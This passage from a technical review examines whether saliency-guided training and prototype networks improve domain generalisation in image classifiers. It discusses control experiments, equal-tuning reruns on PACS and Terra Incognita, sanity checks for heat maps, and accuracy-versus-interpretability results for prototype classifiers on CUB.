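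| Largest gradients (RSC) | 83.43 | 80.31 | 80.85 | 95.99 | 85.15 |

Hiding random features gained 1.3 points, a quarter of RSC's gain of 5.2. DropBlock, which chooses its blocks without computing a gradient or a heat map, gained 2.5 points, almost half of RSC's gain. The rest of RSC's gain is evidence that targeting the mask helps. RSC's lead over DropBlock is largest on sketches, at 4.4 points, and almost disappears on photographs.

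This is the most direct test of the map's role in a domain generalisation method, but the way the methods were tuned weakens it. Huang and colleagues report each alternative at its best settings without saying how many they tried, and they refined RSC itself step by step on the same target domains. They also give no margins of error. In DomainBed, where every method gets the same tuning budget, RSC does no better than ordinary training, so there is no gain for the map to explain. Random masks have not been tested under the same conditions.

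Schmidt did not run this control for DivCAM. All twelve versions in the thesis use the Grad-CAM map to choose which region to mask. DivCAM performs about as well as ordinary training, which could therefore mean that the map doesn't help, or that it helps but masking hurts about as much. Schmidt reports that masking every image in a batch works relatively poorly.

### Irrelevant and random cues in question answering

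Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran the wrong-annotation control in *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA*. In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives an image and a question and chooses an answer. It can often answer correctly without using the image. If most bananas in the training data are yellow, for example, "yellow" is usually the right answer to a question about a banana's colour. The study used the VQA-CP dataset, which exposes this reliance on common answers because the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test data.

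The study examined two methods, HINT and SCR, that fine-tune a trained model to rely on image regions people consider important. HINT compares the model's ranking of the regions, computed from gradients, with the human ranking and penalises disagreements. SCR penalises the model if an important region affects a wrong answer more than the correct one. Both had considerably improved accuracy on VQA-CP, which their designers attributed to better visual grounding, meaning that the model based its answers on the right part of the image.

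Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with irrelevant regions and with random importance scores, and the improvements were similar to those with the human cues. They concluded that both methods work as regularisers that keep the model from overfitting to the language of the questions.

To test this explanation, they designed a penalty that uses no visual cues at all. The model computes a separate probability $p_a$ for each possible answer $a$, and the penalty pushes all of them towards zero:

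$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sum_a \log(1-p_a)$$

The derivative of each term with respect to that answer's score is $p_a$, so the penalty pushes an answer with a probability of 0.9 nine times as strongly as one with a probability of 0.1. In a model that has memorised the usual answers, the penalty acts most strongly on those answers. Training with this penalty came close to the best results of the time on VQA-CP.

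This is strong evidence against the original explanation of why HINT and SCR work. It applies less directly to images of animals, because the false cue in VQA-CP is in the question, where no visual annotation can mark it. The VQA-CP test data also favour any method that makes a model less likely to give the answers that were common in training. When the false cue is a background outside the annotated region, wrong annotations should do more harm, because they would train the network to use the cue.

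Two later studies defend visual guidance. In one of them, *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) accept that earlier gains persisted with random cues, but report that better training objectives can make human cues useful. Their method trains the model to answer correctly from the important regions alone, become uncertain when those regions are missing, keep its answer when unimportant regions change, and produce explanations that match the human ones. They report higher accuracy on test data both like and unlike the training data.

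Ying and colleagues also found that predictions were more accurate when the explanations were both plausible and faithful, but not when they were only plausible. Human agreement with a heat map is therefore a poor measure of success unless the map also reflects what the model computes. Three of their four objectives involve changing the model's input and checking its output, much like the perturbation training that Heo and colleagues recommend.

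Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, question the test conditions. VQA models often receive features from an object detector instead of the image itself. If the detector missed or misidentified the relevant object, a human cue points to a region whose features do not contain the answer. Reich and Schultz report that grounding methods can be much more effective when training and testing correct for this. Poor image features may therefore partly explain the negative result, although they would not explain why random cues helped.

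### Better-placed maps on medical images

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) asked whether, when guided training improves both a network's heat maps and its accuracy on new data, the better maps cause the better accuracy. If they do, the networks whose maps moved furthest towards the region experts marked should also generalise best.

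Their experiments included synthetic images and chest X-rays pooled from different sources, with a correlation between source and diagnosis that changed between training and testing. They compared several ways of using masks during training. Some penalise the gradient outside the mask, as RRR does. Others act on the features. If $\phi$ is the feature extractor and $m$ a mask that keeps only the relevant region, a penalty of the second kind has the form

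$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{features}} = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x \odot m)\rVert$$

This loss is zero when removing the background leaves the features unchanged. It doesn't use a heat map, so heat maps can still provide a separate measurement afterwards.

The masks improved accuracy on shifted data, by an amount that depended on how severe the shift was. But Viviano and colleagues found that this improvement did not correspond strongly to how far the heat maps had moved towards the experts' regions. They suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always lie in a particular part of the image, as when one hospital's scanner produces darker images.

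These results do not rule out that mask-based training works, and they are consistent with the earlier finding that ISNet did better than a classifier that saw only the lungs. Bassi and colleagues did not train ISNet with wrong masks, so it is unclear how much of its large gain depends on marking the lungs correctly.

The correspondence can also be weak because the map is a poor measure of how much the network relies on the background. If a gradient map misses part of the background's influence, two networks can have similar maps but rely on the background to different degrees. Changing the background and measuring how often the prediction changes would avoid this problem, as long as unnatural features introduced by the edit do not affect the prediction.

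### What the sanity checks test

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a heat map depends on the network it is meant to explain. One test replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so its maps should change. The other test trains a network on randomly shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

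Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation, which sends only positive signals back through the network, did not. Its maps barely changed when the higher layers were randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no learning. A person might well find such a map convincing because it traces the outline of the bird.

A map that fails these tests is a bad training signal, and a penalty on it shows why. Let $M(x,\theta)$ be the map for image $x$ in a network with weights $\theta$, and let $A$ be the human annotation. The penalty changes the weights through

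$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\lVert M(x,\theta)-A\rVert^2 = 2\left(\frac{\partial M}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\big(M(x,\theta)-A\big)$$

If the map does not depend on a layer's weights, the penalty's derivative with respect to those weights is zero, so the penalty cannot correct that layer, however wrong the map looks. With such a map, a masking method such as DivCAM would hide the same edges whatever the network had learned. This could still work as a regulariser, but it would not be self-challenging.

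Grad-CAM passed, so the methods in the earlier sections that use it avoid this failure. But this is a minimal test, and Adebayo and colleagues ran it on networks whose training had not involved the maps. When a map is a training target, a network can learn to improve it without changing what the prediction relies on, as Bassi and colleagues argue for GAIN and as the tanh curve in the previous section shows for gradients. Researchers would therefore have to check faithfulness again after guided training.

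Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute part of the original interpretation, arguing that the tasks themselves can make two maps look alike. If the only informative part of an image is the object in the middle, a trained network and a partly random one may both produce maps of the middle. Using simple tasks they designed, they found that some of the earlier conclusions may reflect the task more than the explanation method. Their criticism doesn't affect the argument about zero derivatives, but a visual comparison may not be enough to show that a map is independent of the weights.

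### Finding a cue that nobody expects

Many corrections begin when a person notices the false cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this step in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted cues in training images, including visible marks and a background blur, and confirmed that the trained networks relied on them. They then tested whether explanations would reveal the cue to someone who did not know about it.

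The study tested heat maps, scores for human-defined concepts, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. All three kinds of explanation were ineffective when the user did not know the cue, especially when it was hard to see, like the blur. A heat map might highlight the area around a dog, but the user would probably not think of blur. Concept scores have a more basic limitation, because the user must name a concept before measuring it.

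Heat maps also sometimes made a network appear to use a planted cue when it did not. An expert who then penalised the highlighted region could remove useful evidence and lower accuracy. In the two-feature example, the expert would be penalising a background that the classifier had never relied on, or mistaking the animal's shape for the false cue.

This finding matters more for methods that depend on an expert recognising a bad reason, such as ProtoPDebug and Ross and colleagues' proposal to show an expert several networks. Outlining the cow requires no knowledge of the false cue, since anything outside the outline is suspect, and RSC and DivCAM do not need a person to read the map at all.

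### The baselines move as much as the gains

The remaining control is equal tuning. Chen and Seghouane (2026), in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*, reran about a dozen methods with ResNet-50, using the same batch size, dropout rate, label smoothing and 5,000 training steps for all of them, with three random seeds. The table compares published and rerun accuracy for four of these methods. SagNet tries to make a network less dependent on style, and RDM makes the distributions of the losses similar across source domains.

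| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 → 84.1 | 77.5 → 74.5 | 66.5 → 67.1 | 46.1 → 49.0 | 68.9 → 68.7 |
| CORAL | 86.2 → 82.9 | 78.8 → 75.6 | 68.7 → 67.3 | 47.6 → 41.6 | 70.3 → 66.9 |
| SagNet | 86.3 → 82.7 | 77.8 → 73.8 | 68.1 → 64.8 | 48.6 → 47.7 | 70.2 → 67.2 |
| RDM | 87.2 → 85.3 | 78.4 → 74.6 | 67.3 → 68.0 | 47.5 → 49.5 | 70.1 → 69.4 |

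CORAL's published average is 1.4 points above that of ordinary training (ERM), but in the rerun it is 1.8 points below. On Terra Incognita, ERM's score rose by 2.9 points with no change in method, which put it above DivCAM-S's 48.0%.

The rerun does not settle which method is best. It used a single configuration for every method, but CORAL has its own loss weight, and a poor value for it could explain much of the drop. Chen and Seghouane also ran a grid search for the architecture of their own method, CPCNet, whose average of 69.5% is only 0.1 points above RDM's. The scores reported as rerun for another method, ARM, match the published ones on Office-Home and Terra Incognita to the last decimal, including the margins of error, so they look like copies.

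Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) made the comparison harder still for new methods with ERM++, a baseline that improves ERM's training procedure. It uses held-out source data to decide how long to train, then trains on all the source data, and averages the network's weights over many training steps. It has no heat maps, prototypes or losses that compare domains.

*What's in a Latent?* (Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2025) reports that ERM++ raised accuracy from 83.8% to 88.0% on PACS and from 47.0% to 50.7% on Terra Incognita. The 4.2-point gain on PACS is almost as large as the 4.5 points originally reported for RSC, which used the same type of network and started from almost the same accuracy. This similarity does not prove that RSC's gain came from tuning, but a gain of that size does not indicate that a method found the right evidence.

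Small gains are the most vulnerable to this objection. Zunino and colleagues' gain from object outlines was about 1.3 points, and they did not test wrong outlines. TIDE's gains of 14 points or more on unseen domains are too large to dismiss as ordinary variation in a baseline. The important control missing for TIDE is a run in which the contrastive loss uses randomly placed regions instead of whiskers and ears.

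### Gains on top of a stronger baseline

Thomas and Ghadiyaram also tested whether their method, GUIDE, still helps when training is better. GUIDE clusters the training images using features from a second, frozen network. It maps each cluster's centre into the feature space of the main network, a ResNet-50, and attaches the result to the features of every image in that cluster. The classifier thus receives a rough description of the style or setting along with the image. A test image gets the description of the nearest cluster.

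| Training | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.8 | 47.0 |
| GUIDE | 87.1 | 51.3 |
| ERM++ | 88.0 | 50.7 |
| GUIDE with ERM++ | 89.2 | 53.6 |

GUIDE gains 3.3 points over ERM on PACS but only 1.2 over ERM++. On Terra Incognita, it gains 4.3 points over ERM and 2.9 over ERM++. The better training in ERM++ therefore provides some of the same benefit as GUIDE, but not all of it. Schmidt's thesis predates ERM++, so it doesn't compare DivCAM or the prototype classifiers with that baseline.

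GUIDE's scores also have a selection problem. Thomas and Ghadiyaram tried several numbers of clusters and reported the best test accuracy for each target domain. The table also shows results from the better of two frozen image generators for each dataset, DiT for PACS and Stable Diffusion 2.1 for Terra Incognita.

The comparison of frozen networks is a useful control. When an ordinary ResNet-50 supplies the clusters, they add little outside knowledge, but GUIDE still reaches 49.8% on Terra Incognita, 2.8 points above ERM. About two thirds of the gain on that dataset therefore does not depend on the image generator. With the same control, the gain is only 1.0 point on PACS and averages 0.4 over four datasets, compared with 2.3 for Stable Diffusion.

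### What the pretrained network contributes

More pretraining data does not guarantee a better result in this setup. Clusters from CLIP gave an average of 68.4%, below ERM's 68.7%. Thomas and Ghadiyaram found that CLIP's clusters hardly matched the domains, whereas those from the image generators often did. GUIDE uses CLIP only to describe clusters, so this result does not measure how well CLIP itself would classify the images.

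Replacing the main network has a much larger effect. Chen and Seghouane trained PP-CPCNet, a variant of their method, on ResNet-50, on the transformer DeiT-B and on VMamba-B, a newer type of network that processes image patches as sequences. All three were already pretrained:

| Network | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.1 | 75.3 | 69.1 | 47.5 | 69.2 |
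| DeiT-B | 89.5 | 79.5 | 77.6 | 43.8 | 72.6 |
| VMamba-B | 92.9 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 57.7 | 77.2 |

Changing from ResNet-50 to VMamba-B raised the average by 8.0 points, while adding PP-CPCNet to a ResNet-50 raised it by 0.5 over ERM. The larger networks were also trained with a different optimiser and for twice as many steps, so pretraining and architecture may not account for the whole difference. This comparison has no ERM scores for the larger networks, so the method's own contribution on them is unknown.

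DeiT-B scored 8.5 points higher than ResNet-50 on Office-Home but 3.7 points lower on Terra Incognita. This fits Yu and colleagues' suspicion that pretraining helps most when the target images resemble the pretraining images. VMamba-B scored 10.2 points higher than ResNet-50 at Terra Incognita's new sites but still misclassified more than 40% of the images there.

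## What interpretability costs in accuracy, and whether it is gained

A guided network or a prototype classifier that is only as accurate as an ordinarily trained network may be the better choice if people can understand it. That depends on how much accuracy the method loses on familiar data and in new domains, and on whether it makes the network easier to understand. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a prototype network could lose two points of accuracy on photographs and gain five on drawings, but have prototypes that nobody can interpret.

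### The trade-off and Rudin's reply

The usual argument for a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is that requiring interpretability limits the choice of models. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all models a researcher might train, $\mathcal{G}$ the interpretable models in that set, and $R$ a model's error rate on data like the training data. The lowest $R$ in $\mathcal{G}$ cannot be below the lowest $R$ in $\mathcal{F}$, because every model in $\mathcal{G}$ is also in $\mathcal{F}$.

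However, training has to choose a model from a limited number of examples, and a smaller set leaves less room for a bad choice. If the set contains $N$ models and there are $n$ examples, then with at least 95% probability the training error of every model lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln 40}{2n}}$$

of its true error. With 1,000 images, this margin is 9 percentage points for a million models and 34 points for $10^{100}$ models. With 100,000 images, it shrinks to 0.9 and 3.4 points. Restricting the choice to interpretable models can therefore raise accuracy when data are scarce, even if it lowers accuracy when they are plentiful.

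*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) treats interpretability as a restriction on the model, without settling on a definition, and shows that every possible relationship between accuracy and interpretability can occur. The restriction can also make training computationally harder. However, the paper cites medical work in which people rejected the more accurate models because they could not interpret them.

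Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, argues that the trade-off is often absent. For a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, consider all models that are almost as accurate as the best one, $f^*$:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{f\in\mathcal{F} : R(f)\le R(f^*)+\varepsilon\}$$

Different training runs tend to produce different models with almost the same accuracy, so the set of such models is often large. Rudin argues that a large and varied set probably includes a simple model, and that researchers should look for it before they settle for a black box. The argument is strongest for tabular data with meaningful variables, such as a defendant's age and number of previous offences, where a short list of rules can be about as accurate as a complex model.

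The argument that one of many equally accurate models is likely to be simple is weaker for photographs. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels will not recognise a cow. Accurate image classifiers need a learned feature extractor, and there can be many equally good ones without any of them being simple. Rudin helped to develop ProtoPNet, which makes the last step of an image network readable as a sum of similarities, but the features it compares remain as hard to understand as those of any other network.

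The argument also concerns data from the source domains, and models that are almost equally accurate there can differ greatly in a new domain. For D-Transformers, changing the rule for choosing among the trained models changed accuracy at one camera location by more than 20 points. If some of the near-equal models are interpretable, a person could check whether they rely on the background, which source accuracy does not reveal. This would be a reason to prefer them even if they are no more accurate on the source domains, as long as their explanations are correct.

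### Prototype networks against their own backbones

The fairest way to measure the cost is to keep the data and the backbone (the feature extractor) the same and change only the classifier on top. *What You See is (Usually) What You Get* (2025), a study of classifiers that combine images with genetic data, includes such a comparison for the image part. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, in per cent:

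| Backbone | Ordinary classifier | ProtoPNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.32 | 79.06 | +0.74 |
| DenseNet-161 | 84.01 | 80.47 | −3.54 |
| VGG-16 | 70.05 | 72.36 | +2.31 |

ProtoPNet loses 0.2 points of accuracy on average, but clearly more on the strongest backbone. The range of accuracy changes is almost the same as in the original ProtoPNet paper's tests on cropped bird images.

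Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, compare more recent designs on CUB, the dataset of 200 bird species. In PIP-Net, each feature map of the backbone acts as a prototype, and the patches of an image are pushed towards matching just one prototype each. LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture. InfoDisent and ProtoQuant leave the backbone as it is and train only what comes after it. Accuracy is in per cent:

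| Classifier | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 88.4 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5 | – |
| InfoDisent | 83.0 | 84.1 |
| ProtoQuant | 82.5 | – |
| PIP-Net | 82.0 | 84.3 |
| LucidPPN | – | 81.5 |

With ResNet-50, the prototype networks score between 2.5 points below the ordinary classifier and 1.0 point above it. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer and stronger network, the three in the table score 4.1 to 6.9 points below the ordinary classifier. The gap is larger on Stanford Dogs, a dataset of 120 breeds, where PIP-Net scores 80.8% and LucidPPN 79.4%, against 92.0% for the ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny. One possible reason is that these classifiers keep only the best match for each prototype, so they discard more evidence when the underlying network is stronger.

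The ResNet-50 comparison may not be entirely fair. The figures for ProtoPool and PIP-Net also appear in other papers, so Janusz and colleagues probably copied them, and the networks may have been pretrained differently. A network pretrained on many wildlife photographs has an advantage in classifying birds that is unrelated to prototypes.

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by training three prototype networks themselves, all on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. On CUB, PIP-Net reached 74.0%, ProtoPNet 70.2% and ProtoPool 67.3%. ProtoPool, the most accurate prototype network in the ResNet-50 column above, came last here, 18 points below its score in that column. Schlinge and colleagues expected lower scores because their training differed from the original procedures, such as by using a coarser grid for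 PIP-Net and shorter prototype vectors for the other two. Their results show how much training conditions affect accuracy, but they did not train an ordinary classifier for comparison, so the accuracy lost by using prototypes can't be measured from this study.

Some recent designs may have no cost at all. Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, report that their prototype network consistently outperforms the same convolutional backbones without prototypes. Earlier networks have to learn the features and the prototypes together, often in several stages and with extra losses to keep the prototypes apart. OPAL fixes the prototypes in advance as perpendicular directions $p_{c,1},\dots,p_{c,m}$, with $m$ of them for each class $c$, and trains only the features. An image's feature vector $z$, scaled to length 1, is then compared with one anchor per class:

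$$a_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_{c,j}, \qquad s_c = -\lVert z-a_c\rVert$$

If a class has three prototypes, an image that matches only one of them has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ with the anchor, while an image that matches all three equally has a similarity of 1. OPAL therefore rewards the network for using all the prototypes of a class, whereas Schmidt's networks seemed to rely on one or two. OPAL also makes the prototypes compete at each position of the grid so that they don't all mark the same spot. Carretero and colleagues used the official training and test sets of five collections of birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers, so their claim is about test images from the same collections as the training images.

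### Purity: does a prototype always show the same thing?

A viewer can only use a prototype as an explanation if it keeps the same meaning from one image to the next. Purity measures this with the body parts that annotators marked on the CUB birds. Take the $n$ image patches that activate a prototype most strongly, usually ten, and find the part that appears in most of them:

$$\text{purity} = \max_k \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\text{part } k \text{ appears in patch } i]$$

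If eight of the ten patches show a wing and five show a head, with some showing both, the purity is 0.8. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, collected accuracy and average purity for several networks on CUB:

| Network | Backbone | Accuracy | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPool | ResNet-50 | 85.5 | 0.35 |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50 | 82.2 | 0.13 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet-50 | 82.0 | 0.63 |
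| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | 79.2 | 0.44 |
| ProtoPShare | ResNet-50 | 74.7 | 0.43 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3 | 0.84 |
| YoursProtoP | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3 | 0.90 |

ProtoPool is the most accurate, but its purity, the average share of a prototype's patches that contain its most frequent part, is only about a third. ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, has almost the same accuracy as PIP-Net with the same backbone but only a fifth of the purity. Across the five ResNet-50 networks, the correlation between accuracy and purity is −0.20, which is too weak and based on too few networks to indicate a trade-off. Changing PIP-Net's backbone to ConvNeXt-Tiny improved both accuracy and purity.

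Purity is a limited measure. It counts a red wing and a grey wing as the same part, although the difference in colour may help identify the species. A prototype that always shows both head and wing can also score 1.0, although a viewer could not tell which one the network uses.

Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, compared six prototype networks under more equal conditions. They trained them all themselves on CUB, with the same backbones and five prototypes per class. Consistency measures whether a prototype marks the same part in different images, and stability whether it still does so when noise is added to the image. Distinctiveness is higher the less the prototypes of a class overlap in the image. The table gives the results for DINOv2, a large transformer pretrained without labels, in per cent:

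| Network | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 88.14 | 2.83 | 80.43 | 10.34 |
| ProtoPNet | 88.16 | 1.30 | 63.84 | 11.99 |
| ProtoPool | 89.90 | 29.27 | 57.49 | 89.62 |
| EvalProtoPNet | 90.06 | 67.80 | 74.40 | 72.12 |
| TesNet | 90.35 | 58.60 | 74.60 | 81.93 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 90.82 | 66.40 | 82.97 | 94.45 |

Accuracy varies by less than three points across the networks, while consistency ranges from 1.3 to 67.8. This fits Rudin's argument, since a researcher could choose a network with much more consistent prototypes without losing accuracy. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the prototypes. The original ProtoPNet classifies 88% of the birds correctly, but its prototypes almost never match the same part of the bird consistently.

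Zhu and colleagues also tested the effect of training for accuracy alone. Their method first finds prototypes by grouping the backbone's features, then fine-tunes the network. Without fine-tuning, accuracy was 77.96% and consistency 63.74. Fine-tuning with only the classification loss raised accuracy to 90.78% but lowered consistency to 55.61. Adding a loss that keeps each patch close to its prototype removed this trade-off, giving an accuracy of 91.02% and a consistency of 66.40.

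The trade-off between interpretability and accuracy remained in a test of concept bottleneck models. A standard model on the same backbone reached 90.06% accuracy and scored 15.63 for the trustworthiness of its concepts. The version built on Zhu and colleagues' prototypes was almost two points less accurate, at 88.18%, but its trustworthiness score was about three times as high, at 47.04.

### Four meanings of a good explanation

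Purity and consistency measure where a prototype's evidence lies. An explanation can do well on them and still fail in other ways, and researchers use at least four different standards:

| Standard | Question | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Does the explanation mark the object or part? | Compare it with an outline or annotated points |
| Plausibility | Does it look right to a person? | Ask viewers to rate it |
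| Faithfulness | Does it mark what the network uses? | Change the evidence and observe the output |
| Usefulness | Does it help a person do something? | Ask people to find the network's errors |

If a classifier recognises cows by the pasture, a heat map that highlights the cow is well localised and plausible but unfaithful, and a farmer who sees it might trust the classifier in a barn. A map that highlights the grass does badly on localisation and plausibility, but it is more useful because it is faithful and lets the farmer see that the classifier relies on the pasture.

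Zunino and colleagues call their guided networks more explainable in the sense that they classify based on the correct evidence. Their method acts on the map during training, so better localisation is expected. Bassi and colleagues' results for GAIN suggest that localisation can improve without the prediction depending less on the background. The crowd workers in Zunino and colleagues' study judged plausibility, which does not measure that dependence either.

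*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, requires a faithful explanation to identify every region that substantially influences the output and no others. Looking at a map cannot establish this, as the sanity checks for saliency maps suggested. A common test deletes pixels in order of their importance on the map and measures how quickly the class score falls. The result depends on the size of the deleted pieces and on what replaces them. For example, replacing unimportant pixels with black squares may lower the score because the network has never seen black squares. Another test also deletes the pixels the map ranks as important from the training images and retrains the network. In that test, several heat-map methods did little better than a random ranking.

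The pictures that accompany prototypes need a similar test. A prototype's picture marks a region, such as a bird's head, and implies that the rest of the image does not matter to that prototype. Janusz and colleagues used a benchmark that alters parts of the image that should be irrelevant. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the change:

| Network | Original images | Altered images | Loss |
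|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.4 | 68.2 | 8.2 |
| TesNet | 81.6 | 75.8 | 5.8 |
| ProtoPool | 80.8 | 76.0 | 4.8 |
| ProtoViT | 85.4 | 82.8 | 2.6 |
| InfoDisent | 83.7 | 67.2 | 16.5 |
| ProtoQuant (ConvNeXt-Tiny) | 87.9 | 86.2 | 1.7 |

ProtoPNet's accuracy drops by eight points, so its predictions depend partly on things not shown in the pictures. This may be because each position in the last layer draws on a wide area, as with Grad-CAM. InfoDisent loses twice as much, even though the strength of its prototypes' responses barely changes, so stable prototypes do not guarantee a stable prediction. ProtoQuant assigns each patch to the nearest entry in a fixed list of learned features, which makes small changes less likely to matter. However, the backbones differ, so its advantage may not come entirely from this design.

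### What people make of prototypes

ProtoPNet compares image patches by their features, and two patches that look quite different to a person can have almost the same features. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed experimentally that deliberate changes to images produced misleading prototype matches, and that ordinary JPEG compression also disturbed the matches. The experiments had no human participants and did not measure how often such mismatches occur in normal use. Still, images from different hospitals or websites may well differ in compression, so a change of source could alter an explanation without any change a viewer would notice.

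Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues (2024), in *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*, note that a single picture doesn't show exactly what a prototype represents. A prototype from a photograph of a blue jay could stand for the colour, shape or texture of its feathers. Their network, ProtoFlow, represents each prototype as a range of possible features and can turn any point in that range back into an image, so a viewer can see what varies and what stays the same. The paper reports accuracy comparable to that of existing prototype networks.

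Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) directly tested how useful explanations are to people in *HIVE*, with nearly 1,000 participants. They studied Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet, a network that scores small patches of an image separately. In one task, participants saw the explanation for a prediction and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for several possible classes and had to pick the correct one. Explanations made people trust predictions, including wrong ones, and did not differ enough for people to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. This is a serious weakness for a classifier in a new domain, because errors are more common there and nobody has labels to reveal them.

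In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi and colleagues (2023) designed a more detailed evaluation for crowd workers that covers the whole decision process as well as the prototypes. A network may have clear prototypes but combine too many of them for a person to follow. Schlinge and colleagues found that 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes were active on an average CUB image, compared with 68 for PIP-Net. Most of ProtoPNet's active prototypes have almost no effect on a given class, because 99.3% of the weights in its last layer are almost zero. That leaves about 14 prototypes per class, of which about three count against it. A person could check 14 similarities, but an explanation that shows only the best few matches is incomplete.

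ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, which reduces the total number. However, it has lower purity than ProtoPNet and also did worse in the user study that Song and colleagues cite.

Michalski and colleagues let people repair prototypes that mix several parts. Their method, YoursProtoP, duplicates such a prototype and trains the two copies to respond to different parts, such as the head and the wing. They recruited 54 people through the online platform Prolific, 18 for each of three datasets. Each participant saw the ten prototypes that an automatic rule had ranked least consistent, decided whether each one was inconsistent, and sorted its patches into two groups. After the network split the prototype, the participant judged whether the new ones were more consistent.

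| Dataset | Judged inconsistent before | Judged more consistent after | Agreement between participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

The task took six to ten minutes on average, so the repair is quick. However, participants knew that the prototypes had just been split according to their own labels, and the study did not compare this with a random split. It also measured whether people found the prototypes consistent, not whether they became better at predicting or correcting the network.

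Splitting ten prototypes left accuracy on CUB unchanged at 84.3%. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds, accuracy fell as Michalski and colleagues split more prototypes. It may therefore be possible to split a few prototypes without losing accuracy, but not to split many.

### New domains

Almost all the comparisons above use test images from the same collection as the training images. The cost of interpretability can look different under a shift, as a small experiment on Californian house prices in *Faithful to What?* (2025) illustrates. It trained a neural network on the middle 80% of the data by income, then trained a linear model to imitate the network. The table gives the typical size of their errors (root mean squared error):

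| Test data | Neural network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of incomes | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The linear model is much less accurate than the network on familiar data. It does better than the network on the highest incomes but worse on the lowest, so simplicity helped with only one of the two shifts. The linear model was also meant to explain the network, but it imitated the network closely only on familiar data and behaved differently elsewhere.

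Schmidt's benchmark results do not suggest that prototypes generally help with images. The concept models on TravelingBirds and ISNet on chest X-rays did much better under a shift, but in both cases the false cue was strong and the researchers had chosen the concepts or lung masks with the task in mind.

Schlinge and colleagues measured some properties of explanations under a domain shift. They used NICO, a collection of images of animals in varied settings, and divided it by colour so that the backgrounds in the test images differed from those in training. All three prototype networks reached about 90% accuracy. ProtoPNet's prototypes reacted more strongly to small changes in brightness, noise and compression on NICO than on birds or cars. Schlinge and colleagues think the network uses simpler features when the classes are easy to tell apart. The new backgrounds might also have contributed,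 but the study had no comparison test with familiar backgrounds.

The most relevant measurement for domain generalisation would be how much the prototypes overlap with the background. Schlinge and colleagues measured this only on CUB, because NICO has no outlines of the animals. Even on familiar birds, ProtoPNet's automatic pruning did not reliably remove prototypes that marked the background, and ProtoPool's prototypes overlapped with the background most.

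*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) cites earlier research on whether heat maps stay consistent under distribution shift. The paper itself studies a different kind of explanation, which breaks a network's hidden activations down into simpler features. A shift changes those activations, and according to the paper, nobody had examined how this affects the explanation's faithfulness. Consistency is not enough for heat maps either, because a map can mark the same wrong region in every domain.

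Schmidt's thesis measures accuracy but does not test the quality of the explanations, so its benchmark scores cannot show whether a small loss of accuracy came with any gain in understanding. Researchers could test this by showing people predictions and explanations from guided and ordinary networks, for PACS sketches or images from new camera sites, and counting how many errors people catch with each type of network.
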